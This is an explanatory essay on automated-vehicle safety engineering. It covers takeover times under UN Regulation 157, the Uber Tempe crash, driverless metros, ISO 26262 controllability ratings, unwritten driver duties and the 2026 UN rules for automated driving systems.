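Level 3 cars need a rule about how much time is enough for a driver to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) provides one for systems that drive on motorways and similar roads, which ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The first version limited the systems to 60 km/h, but the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h.

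When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". Any film or game on the car's own displays stops at once. The car keeps driving, slowing down if necessary, and must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². If it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, it heads for the safest stopping place it can reach. Otherwise, it stops in its own lane.

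At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres or so to stop when braking at that rate. It therefore travels more than half a kilometre in total, unless it slows down while waiting for the driver. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres.

For a known event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before reaching it. But a load may fall off a truck 200 metres ahead, which is five and a half seconds away at 130 km/h. The car must alert the driver as soon as it detects the load, but it cannot wait for a response. The regulation requires the system to manage all situations while active, including failures, and to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. The car may also start its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately if it has a severe fault.

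The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It looks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have shown otherwise in the past 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, and if the driver does nothing for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. With the ten-second wait included, almost a minute could pass between the driver falling asleep and the car starting to stop.

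Ten seconds is slightly more than the sum of the averages that Liang and colleagues calculated, so it is reasonable for a typical driver but tight for a slow one. The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to manage without a person when events move too fast or the driver doesn't respond. A driver who takes over mainly improves the outcome, for example by driving on through roadworks that would otherwise leave the car stopped in a motorway lane.

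### Who still sells it

Carmakers have found this compromise hard to sell. In February 2026, heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that only BMW, in the 7 Series, and Mercedes, in the S-Class and EQS, offered Level 3. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop its system with the 7 Series facelift in April, and that Mercedes was shelving its own as it revised the S-Class. BMWBlog later reported that BMW had confirmed its decision.

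BMW's system cost about €6,000, needed lidar, worked only up to 60 km/h on motorways, and could not be used in rain or near-freezing weather. According to S&P Global (2026), BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, thought demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable. These commercial reasons are not evidence that the handovers were unsafe.

New activity is mostly outside Europe. Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026) reported a Volkswagen Level 3 system in July. The Chinese motoring column 车轮新动态 wrote in *奔驰EQS450L3自动驾驶何时开放* (2026) that China had admitted its first two Level 3 models, the Deepal SL03 and the Arcfox Alpha S6, to pilot schemes in December 2025. BYD is testing at up to 120 km/h, but Matta noted in *BYD gegen Mercedes* that its licence covers only test drives and that a launch might come around 2028. It is unclear whether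 any carmaker still offered Level 3 to private buyers in Europe by the end of 2026.

BMW replaced its system with a cheaper Level 2 motorway assistant, which costs €1,450 as part of a package and works at up to 130 km/h. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to keep watching the road, which the earlier system did not require. Bainbridge thought people could not sustain that kind of attention.

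### Continuous supervision in Tempe

At Level 2, the driver must notice the problem without being asked. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) mentions preliminary crash data suggesting that drivers using such systems may disengage from driving more often. The best-documented failure of this kind of supervision involved a test car whose operator had been hired to watch the road.

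On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

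The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited for one second, because Uber's engineers were worried about braking for false alarms and had programmed the delay. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, which in effect left emergency braking to the operator.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. A few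 months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The crash complicates both sides of the argument. An attentive operator might well have saved Herzberg, and a safety analysis based on an alert operator would have produced a high value for h. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and had few means of noticing when she stopped doing it.

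### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers had proposed removing part of the human fallback on long flights by having one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other slept, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations – Single Pilot Operations*, and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show the arrangement to be as safe as flying with two pilots.

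The reasons largely concerned the handover between people. If the pilot at the controls fell ill or dozed off, nobody in the cockpit would notice, so the aircraft would have to detect it. The resting pilot would then wake up groggy and take over a situation they had not been following. Even on an uneventful flight, a pilot alone at the controls would have nobody to cross-check their work and would sometimes have to leave the controls to use the toilet.

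On Air France 447, the captain returned to a cockpit with two pilots in it and still could not catch up in the time left. The EASA study raises the concern that the second pilot contributes a good deal that no present system replaces. This supports the premise that people matter, at least in airliners, and the study does not report that crews seldom recover.

### Which losses are expensive

The effect of removing a person depends mainly on how long the situation gives them to respond. In a two-second emergency, a supervising driver recovers rarely enough that designers already need an automatic response, so removing the driver changes little. Given an hour, a trained crew may solve a problem that no engineer thought of, and a machine that replaces the crew has to make up for nearly all of that lost ability.

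In an invented example, a fleet meets 100 situations outside its design envelope. Sixty are fast, and drivers recover from 20% of them. Forty are slow, and drivers recover from 99% of them. About 48 situations go unresolved with drivers, and all 100 do without them. Removing the drivers therefore roughly doubles the number of failures. About three-quarters of the extra failures come from the slow situations, even though most situations are fast. If drivers recovered from 99% of all situations, removing them would increase failures a hundredfold.

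That is fairly encouraging for driverless taxis, which can usually stop or consult a remote operator when a problem develops slowly, but less so for airliners over an ocean.

These comparisons all use supervised automation as the baseline, which makes the machine look better. The drivers in the experiments were slow partly because they had been free to read while the automation drove. Someone who had been driving all along would have had both hands on the wheel and would probably have already seen the crashed cars. If a regulator asks a driverless car to match that driver, the poor takeover results do not make that standard any easier to meet.

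## Is the cause AI or the missing person?

The numbered argument for a wider design envelope does not depend on machine learning. A driverless taxi that ran entirely on hand-written rules would still have to do something safe when snow began to fall. Engineers usually make the argument about AI-based systems, which raise a separate concern because learned components can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. The two problems need different remedies, because better training data would still leave no one to take over, and a neural network is no easier to predict with a driver present.

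The effects of using AI are easy to confuse with the effects of having no person to take over. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that traditional safety engineering relies on a fallback to a responsible human operator, deterministic behaviour and well-defined surroundings, and that AI systems break all of these assumptions. Only the loss of deterministic behaviour has much to do with AI. Their main example is an emergency brake, which has to act faster than a driver can, with or without a neural network. Elsewhere in the paper, they clearly separate the difficulties that come from the task from those that come from a particular AI technique.

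One way to test the first reason on its own is to look at systems that use little or no machine learning and where no person can take over in time. If their designers also had to cover more situations, the missing person is enough to explain the extra work.

### Driverless metros

Cities have run trains without drivers for more than 40 years. At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one fully automated metro line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international public transport association. Those lines totaled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro track. The first opened in 1981, so modern machine learning cannot have made them possible.

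The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) safety standard for such trains, *Railway applications* (2009), covers only the requirements needed "to compensate for the absence of a driver or attendant staff". It divides the running of a train into 12 functions and shows who is responsible for each at different grades of automation. The table below groups the functions.

| Function | Semi-automated train | Driverless train | Unattended train |
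|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route, separation and speed | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | System | System | System |
| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | System | System |
| Doors, gaps beside and between cars, safe starting | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains into and out of service, watching their condition | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

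On a semi-automated train, the system already does the driving, which accounts for four of the 12 functions. An unattended train must also provide for the other eight. Most of these concern passengers and the track, and a driver would handle them largely by looking out of the window.

Metro designers relied mostly on safeguards that did not replicate a driver's vision. Those in the standard include barriers along the track, intrusion detectors, enclosed platforms, smoke detectors, protection against flooding, and rules for construction work nearby. The standard applies to trains on their own exclusive guideway and leaves out mainline services, which generally run partly through open country. So the designers added functions to the system but also limited what it could encounter. In the harm-rate formula, they reduced L by keeping people and objects off the track, which nobody can do on an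 ordinary city street.

Even for fenced lines, the IEC calls its list of hazards a minimum and wants a new hazard analysis for every new line. IEC's *Railway applications* (2011), a companion report, lists hazards with their causes, triggers and possible safeguards, based on experience with automated lines in North America, Europe and Asia. It leaves the transport and safety authorities to decide which safeguards a given line needs, because the level of risk people accept varies from place to place.

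Metros are an imperfect test, since staff in the control centre may still handle emergencies. They can arrange an evacuation but are not expected to stop a train in time to avoid someone on the track. Metro trains can also deal with many problems by stopping. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a failed train that comes to a halt as its example of a safe failure.

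### A lunar lander, a reactor and an emergency button

Controllers on Earth cannot fly the last part of a Moon landing by hand, because a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, and a descending spacecraft cannot stop and wait. India's Chandrayaan-2 lander crashed in 2019. S. Somanath, then head of the Indian space agency ISRO, explained in 2023 that its engines had produced more thrust than expected. The resulting errors built up, and the software limited how fast the lander could turn to correct them. The lander was also aiming for a small landing area.

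For Chandrayaan-3, which landed successfully in August 2023, the engineers allowed a much larger landing area and gave the lander more fuel and stronger legs. Somanath described this as designing around what could fail instead of around success. The mission was nearly the same, so this is a clear case of engineers designing for a wider range of conditions without changing the role of AI. But engineers could have anticipated the unexpected thrust, since any lander's designers must consider engine thrust. The earlier design left too little room for error in it. The crash is more direct evidence for wider margins on known quantities than for preparing for situations nobody has thought of.

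Nuclear engineers can also postpone the takeover. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for three days after an accident without any action by the operators, using gravity-fed water and natural circulation. The designers have to plan for those three days without relying on the operators, but the operators get time to think, which the pilots of Air France 447 did not have.

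Garmin's Autoland takes over a small airplane when its pilot cannot fly. It picks a runway, flies there, lands and stops the airplane. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025. Autoland broadcasts what it is doing and leaves everyone else to keep clear, so it doesn't have to negotiate with air traffic control as a pilot would. This is reasonable for a system that flies only in emergencies, but it would be a poor arrangement for routine flights.

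These cases show that losing the person can be enough to create extra design work. Some designers changed the surroundings, and others limited how long or how often the machine had to operate without human help, so the extra work need not involve making the machine handle more situations in normal service.

### What an open environment demands of any system

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a paper on automated driving, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers blame AI for too much. They are from the Technical University of Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon.

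Their question can be answered only if "AI" has a definite meaning. They object that the European Union's AI Act defines it so broadly that any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules could qualify. They prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, which says an AI model draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This covers everything learned from data and some older expert systems that reason from stored facts.

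Earlier work by Burton and Herd argued that engineers must define an AI model's inputs with great care when it operates in an open world. Nolte and colleagues agree, but they argue that "classic" systems in the same surroundings need the same care. A public street is an open environment whatever software the car runs. In either case, engineers have to record their assumptions about the street, monitor the vehicles in service, and update them when an assumption proves wrong. In severe cases, the operator should be able to take the whole fleet out of service.

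They illustrate this with a hypothetical car driving past a row of parked vehicles. A pedestrian steps out from between two of them, and the car is going too fast to stop. When the engineers analyse the car's behaviour, they find that nobody had specified that hidden areas may contain pedestrians. That omission would be just as dangerous in a car without machine learning. Using machine learning adds the requirement that the training data include labelled examples of hidden areas.

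The missing statement about hidden areas is an insufficient specification, meaning that the requirements leave out something that matters. The alternative is insufficient performance, in which the requirements are adequate but a component fails to meet them, for example when a detector misses a pedestrian in plain view. Learned components are prone to insufficient performance, but other components can have it too. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers that produce false radar reflections and lens flare that distorts a camera image.

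In the Uber crash in Tempe, the failure to plan for pedestrians outside a crosswalk was an insufficient specification, while the repeated misclassification may have been a performance problem in a learned component. A better classifier might have prevented the crash, but the existing one might also have been good enough if the system had kept a record of where Herzberg had been.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend using causal models of the environment and the system to find more of the gaps in a specification. These models would let engineers state more rigorously whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. They expect some uncertainty to remain because both the environment and the system are complex, and they want engineers to keep revisiting the safety argument and to be open about its weak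 points. The uncertainty that comes from the environment is present whether or not the system uses machine learning.

In their position paper, Nolte and colleagues use an invented example to show that engineers can, in theory, separate the two sources of risk. They do not measure how much each source contributes in a real fleet. They also accept that AI brings its own risks.

### What learned components add

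The safety researcher Koopman sums up the opposing view as "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The "Vee" is the usual V-shaped diagram of a development process, in which engineers work down from requirements to components and then back up through matching tests. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open environment breaks it too. Both can be true, and learning makes the problem worse in at least three ways.

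The first is that data takes the place of written requirements. Engineers supply labelled pictures of pedestrians instead of describing them in pixels, and these pictures become a large part of the specification. The engineers then need to know whether the pictures cover the conditions that matter. Rueß and Burton describe one approach, which is to divide the surroundings by features, such as day or night and wet or dry, and sample every combination. With n features of two values each, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Ten features give 1,024, 20 give about a million, and 30 give more than a billion. They consider this impractical for many of the settings that interest engineers, though approximations can reduce the work.

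Testers of hand-written software face the same combinations, but a written rule can apply to a great many of them, and an engineer can read the rule to see which. A set of pictures gives no such assurance about cases that fall between the ones shown.

That leads to the second difficulty, weak generalisation. A small change in the input can produce a large change in a network's output. Rueß and Burton give a definition of the property engineers would like to have instead. A network is locally ε-resilient at an input x if it gives the same or a similar output for every input x′ whose distance from x is less than ε:

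d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ output(x′) ≈ output(x)

If this holds at every possible input, the network is globally ε-resilient. In practice, a useful classifier can't give exactly the same answer to every pair of neighbouring inputs, because the answer has to change somewhere between a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of a lamp post. Resilience also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A network could label a mattress in the road as a shadow and keep that label through every small change of lighting. Resilience to small changes offers limited help in the situations discussed here, which may resemble nothing in the training data.

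The third difficulty, opacity, matters most to Bloomfield and Rushby. Engineers of the most critical computer-based systems typically have to justify a claim of less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone would require about three billion trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as in the driving example. In practice, engineers combine testing with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is infeasible at present for learned components, because developers produce them by experiment and cannot follow their internal workings in detail.

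Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems that check their behaviour. The alternative is to try to make the learned parts themselves trustworthy through careful training and examination. But a checker in a driverless car also has to locate the other vehicles, which is hard to do without machine learning. They therefore accept that most designs will need some of each approach.

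Their objection is about what engineers can justify before a system goes into service. A learned component might perform very well for years even though no one could show beforehand that it would. The objection also holds when the car has a driver, so this part of the case for AI being special does not depend on the missing person.

Ordinary code can also be opaque. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study that described a car's conventionally written acceleration software as "untestable", partly because so many processes could read the sensor data at unpredictable times. Bloomfield and Rushby say their approach closely resembles methods that engineers developed years ago for bought-in software and for "Software Of Uncertain Pedigree". Engineers could in principle rewrite such software in a form they understood, but nobody knows how to write rules that recognise pedestrians as well as a trained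 network does.

### Why the two causes tend to arrive together

In practice, systems often use AI because the person has been removed. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) compares a traditional control system with an autonomous one. The designers of the traditional system can bound its surroundings by setting limits on physical variables such as temperature or speed. People interpret everything else and pass their decisions to the system as a fixed set of commands.

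When those tasks move to the machine, it has to interpret its surroundings and its goals, and both are hard to bound at design time. For example, it must infer from camera pixels that a child is about to cross. Engineers often have no model for that inference, so they use one learned from data. According to Rueß and Burton, engineers often use machine learning because the inputs are messy and incomplete, but it then adds uncertainty of its own.

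This makes it difficult to assign blame in a driverless taxi. Its designers use learned perception largely because there is no driver to watch the street and no fence to keep people off it. Metro designers avoided much of the problem by using barriers to keep pedestrians out, so the train does not need to recognise them. Some carmakers have tried to do something similar by collecting so many driving scenarios that the car would run on what Rueß and Burton call a "digital rail". Rueß and Burton doubt that anyone could tell when the collection was large enough.

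The two causes also multiply each other's effects. Take the invented vehicle from the harm-rate formula, whose driver recovered from 99 in 100 situations outside its envelope. If learned components triple the rate of such situations and change nothing else, the harm rates are:

| | Harm rate with a driver | Harm rate without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional components | 1 in 10 million hours | 10 in 1 million hours |
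| Learned components | 3 in 10 million hours | 30 in 1 million hours |

Removing the driver multiplies the rate of harmful events by 100, and adding the learned components multiplies it by three, so doing both multiplies it by 300. The learned components add only two harmful events per 10 million hours when a driver is there to catch their mistakes, but 200 when there is no driver. A weakness that was tolerable in a driver-assistance system may therefore be unacceptable in a driverless one, even though the network is the same.

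The factor of three could just as well be a third. A learned detector may recognise a fallen tree that no hand-written rule would have identified, and NASA's Learn-to-Fly software levelled an airplane that its human pilot could not. If learned components reduce the number of situations that a vehicle cannot handle, they partly compensate for the missing driver, but because they are opaque, it is hard to show in advance that they will.

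The four possible combinations leave designers with quite different jobs:

| | Conventional components | Learned components |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can take over in time** | **Airliner autopilot.** Listed flight conditions and faults, clear warnings, and a disengagement that the crew can manage. The crew deals with the rest. | **Level 2 car with a neural network that finds lane markings.** Training data for the roads it will use, and a way to keep the driver watching for its mistakes. |
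| **No timely takeover** | **Unattended metro.** The driver's former functions, including doors, obstacles and fire, on a track that barriers keep largely clear. | **Driverless taxi.** The driver's former functions on an open street, a safe response when conditions leave its domain, and evidence that its learned perception is good enough for both. |

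## Writing the absent driver's duties into requirements

Before engineers can give a driverless taxi the driver's duties, they have to find out what those duties were. Steering and stopping at red lights are easy to list. Other duties are implicit in the safety analysis of parts such as the brakes, which may be safe enough only because a driver can compensate when they fail. Many more don't appear in any engineering document, because everyone assumed a driver would handle them.

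### How a driver lowers a hazard's rating

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for dangers caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers who apply it list a system's possible malfunctions and score each one on three scales for every driving situation where it could do harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains the scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often vehicles are in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects how likely an average driver is to avoid the harm by reacting in time, which is difficult or impossible at C3.

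The three scores determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (the least strict) to D. Adding the scores is the quickest way to find the level. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower, or any score is zero, the standard requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

Suppose a car's brakes lose their power assistance in town. The car could hit and kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Cars brake in traffic all the time, so the exposure is E4. The driver can still stop the car by pressing much harder on the pedal, and the analysts judge that nearly everyone would manage this, so they choose C1. The total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is level B. Without a driver, nobody can press harder, so controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the same fault is now at level D.

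Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written in collaboration with the truck maker Scania, reproduces the standard's full table. These rows show how much difference the driver makes:

| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |

In the third row, a fault that needed no special safety measures in a driven car needs level B measures in a driverless one.

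A higher level makes development more expensive. For random hardware failures that would violate the safety goal, engineers aim for no more than 100 in a billion hours at level B and no more than 10 at level D. The level also applies to every requirement and component that serves the goal. If level D software shares a computer with less critical software, engineers must develop all of it to level D unless they can show that the other programs cannot interfere with it. A manufacturer relying on a part's service record instead must show fewer than 100 incidents in a billion hours at level B and fewer than one at level D.

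Engineers can reduce the cost by splitting a level D requirement between two redundant parts, each developed to level B, provided the two are sufficiently independent. For example, a taxi might have a second way of applying its brakes. But road conditions can remove the redundancy. Mohan imagines a camera and a radar that both watch the area beside a vehicle. If road spray blinds the camera 40% of the time, the vehicle has only the radar during that time, and the safety argument fails even though neither device has broken.

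The rating also reflects the driver's contribution only roughly. The standard's guidance reserves C1 for situations in which at least 99% of drivers would usually avoid harm, and uses C3 when fewer than 90% would. If exactly 99% recovered, removing the driver would multiply the harm by 100, as in the harm-rate formula, but the hardware target is only ten times stricter at level D than at level B. Level D also requires stricter development, and Schildbach says finished systems generally do much better than the targets, but he still considers the stated failure rates too high for automated vehicles to gain acceptance.

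The controllability scale also has a ceiling. If 80% of drivers would survive a certain steering fault, it is already at C3, and it stays there when the driver leaves. The share of faults that end in harm rises from 20% to 100%, but the letter doesn't change. (Some engineers have proposed replacing controllability with another metric, "transferability", for vehicles without a driver.)

### Parts designed for a driven car

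Most companies add automation to an existing vehicle rather than design a driverless one from nothing, because reusing parts saves a great deal of money. Mohan reports that a single Scania truck from 2013, before any automated driving, had about 1,400 functional elements with about 15,000 communication links between them. Wherever the automation relies on one of those elements, engineers have to check whether its original rating depended on a driver.

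The requirements also have to cover faults that a driver would notice. A driver would smell smoke if a short circuit in the entertainment system started a fire. Software might detect the short circuit, but it won't detect the fire without a sensor in the right place. Mohan's other examples include microphones to locate an approaching siren and a way to check that the tyres have enough tread before the vehicle sets off.

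Such dependencies are easy to miss because the subsystems all have the correct paperwork. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) warns about developers who argue that a vehicle is safe because its subsystems conform to ISO 26262. The ratings of those subsystems may include credit for a competent driver, and the automation then inherits that driver's duties without anyone having assigned them. Automation developers who cannot see the vehicle maker's analysis may have to guess what the duties are.

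Koopman, Kane and Black list some emergencies that drivers handle, drawn from what they have noted or experienced themselves. Drivers keep control after a tyre bursts, reach the roadside after debris has wrecked the windscreen, and pump the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system fails on a slippery surface. If the lights fail at speed, they stop using whatever light is available. A machine may do better at some of these tasks. Lidar supplies its own light, so a car that relies on it may hardly need headlights to see.

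Developers can fix this by obtaining or reconstructing the original assumptions, then showing that the automation can do what the driver did. In the brake example, they could upgrade the power assistance to level D or let the automation stop the car through a second circuit. If the vehicle maker will not share its analysis, Koopman, Kane and Black recommend analysing the vehicle's likely failures afresh and treating every defect reported in comparable cars as possible. Those defects include uncommanded acceleration and a drivetrain signal that gave the opposite of the actual direction of travel.

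Defect reports are probably incomplete, though, because drivers may never complain about a fault they deal with easily. The faults with the most controllability credit could therefore be the hardest to find in the records.

### What nobody wrote down

A controllability score is at least documented. By contrast, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that most requirements for conventional systems specify little about what the person should do. The people who write these requirements assume that any trained driver or pilot will behave professionally. When software takes over the job, its requirements have the same gap.

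One suggested starting point is how people qualify for the work. A licensing test shows which skills and rules the authorities consider important, although assessors may need to test software differently. A written exam works for people because they cannot memorise every answer and have to reason about the subject. Software could store all the answers without being able to apply any of them, so assessors would do better to test it in scenarios or, where possible, prove mathematically that it always behaves as required.

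The harder part is what a licensing test leaves out because every candidate has it. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. An experienced pilot may recognise a noise as bad without ever having heard it before, and any pilot can be expected not to want to crash. (On the other hand, nobody needs to check whether an autopilot is too conceited to accept criticism of its flying.)

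Software requirements must also rule out solutions that no sensible person would consider. An automated air traffic control system could keep all aircraft safely apart by letting none take off. Fisher and colleagues therefore want regulators to state how much traffic the system must handle. Similarly, a driverless taxi could stay parked to meet a rule against collisions.

Professionals sometimes have to break rules. If a drone is going to crash, its operator should let it cross a forbidden boundary into an empty area rather than keep it inside the boundary and bring it down among people. Fisher and colleagues propose separating the part of a system that follows rules from a part that applies more general principles when the rules do not fit, as a pilot relies on airmanship. Engineers can check whether such a system puts people's safety before boundaries, but it is less clear how they would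 check its principles in a situation where nobody has worked out the right answer.

California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, took a more direct approach by listing 28 driving competencies. Some are skills any learner practises, such as merging at low speed, following another car in stop-and-go traffic and finding a parking space. Others concern work zones, detours and emergency vehicles. Another is responding to members of the public who direct traffic after a crash, which drivers do without training.

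Engineers can build to a list like this and regulators can check cars against it, but it doesn't specify how good each ability must be. A car that obeys everyone who waves at it would be easy to hijack, while one that obeys only uniformed officers might ignore a bystander and drive through the scene of an accident. A human driver decides whom to trust by looking at the wrecked cars, the person's manner and what other drivers are doing. Engineers would have to turn all of these cues into requirements or training data.

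### Limits the vehicle must enforce itself

One of the driver's unwritten duties is deciding when not to drive. Conventional safety cases often rely on an operator to keep the system inside its stated environment, as when a pilot declines to fly into extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this is inadequate for a driverless vehicle, which may have to refuse to start a trip in unsuitable conditions. It must also respond acceptably when changing conditions force it outside its operational design domain, such as when torrential rain falls despite a sunny forecast.

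The vehicle first has to recognise that it has reached a limit, which Koopman and Widen consider even harder than stopping safely. If few people in the training data wore yellow, for instance, the software might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It might also class the tape around an emergency scene as flimsy plastic that is safe to drive through.

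Stopping can itself be dangerous. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, some of them by stopping in the way. None definitely led to anyone being harmed, but the vehicles could delay emergency crews and distracted them. In another case, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person underneath. Pulling over is normally good after a crash, but a human driver would have known why it was wrong here.

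Koopman and Widen conclude that the definition of safety has to change. ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. They would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One constraint would usually be a limit on total risk, and others would come from the law, ethics and the people the vehicle affects. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Those vehicles would do better on a measure of total harm, but many people would find the result unacceptable.

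Constraints can also be a practical way to handle situations too complicated to analyse in full. Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi should leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software detects no risk of a collision. It should also avoid a street where another robotaxi has just become stuck. Engineers can write both rules without predicting where the fire will be.

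Koopman and Widen would also remove the words "for a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. In practice, this may lead to much the same engineering work as the SACE guidance, which has a separate claim about what happens outside the operating context. But under their wording, a developer could not call a vehicle acceptably safe just because it behaves well in good conditions. A drawback is that somebody has to decide which people count as affected and which of their demands become constraints. They offer the definitions as the start of a discussion.

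### Using prompts to find omissions

UL 4600, an American safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, offers developers some help with finding missing duties. It requires a safety case and includes long lists of "prompt elements", topics that developers should consider when writing it. Many of them concern unusual conditions in the operational design domain. Developers may set some prompts aside, but they have to give a reason for many of those.

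Without a list of prompts, an assessor may not notice that a document never mentions fire. If fire is on the list, the developers must either explain how the vehicle would detect a fire and what its passengers should do, or record why the question does not apply. An assessor can then challenge that reason.

The standard also highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers usually consider a vehicle safe if each hazard is acceptable on its own. That can be misleading when there are many hazards. If a vehicle has 1,000 hazards and each causes harm once in 100 million hours, together they cause harm once in 100,000 hours. A driver who could deal with most hazards used to keep the total risk down, so adding up the risks matters more when there is no driver.

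Prompts can pass one team's experience on to another, but they may not reveal a situation that everyone has overlooked. UL 4600 also lets whoever writes the safety case define what "safe" means for their vehicle. That freedom may help a careful team, but it also allows a team that mainly wants a certificate to choose a definition that is easy to meet. Koopman and Widen warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to read definitions in whichever way costs them least.

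### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The rules apply to Level 3 and above, including vehicles in which nobody is available to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the forum also amended roughly 90 existing regulations so that they still apply to automated vehicles, including those without a driver's controls.

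The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country can choose whether to write it into its own law.

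Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. It also covers the unwritten duties that Fisher and colleagues describe, since a competent driver would recognise a bystander directing traffic or a scene that calls for a detour. But it leaves the manufacturer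 to work out what such a driver would do.

The people drafting the rules ran into the same difficulty. In May, they considered a proposal to count animals as road users, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether this change would require vehicles to respond to insects, which driving licences have never had to specify for human drivers, and the group postponed the question until July.

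Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes other requirements from the January draft. A system's driving must not cause a collision, and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. The draft set no numerical performance limits, unlike UN Regulation 157, which sets a ten-second wait for the driver.

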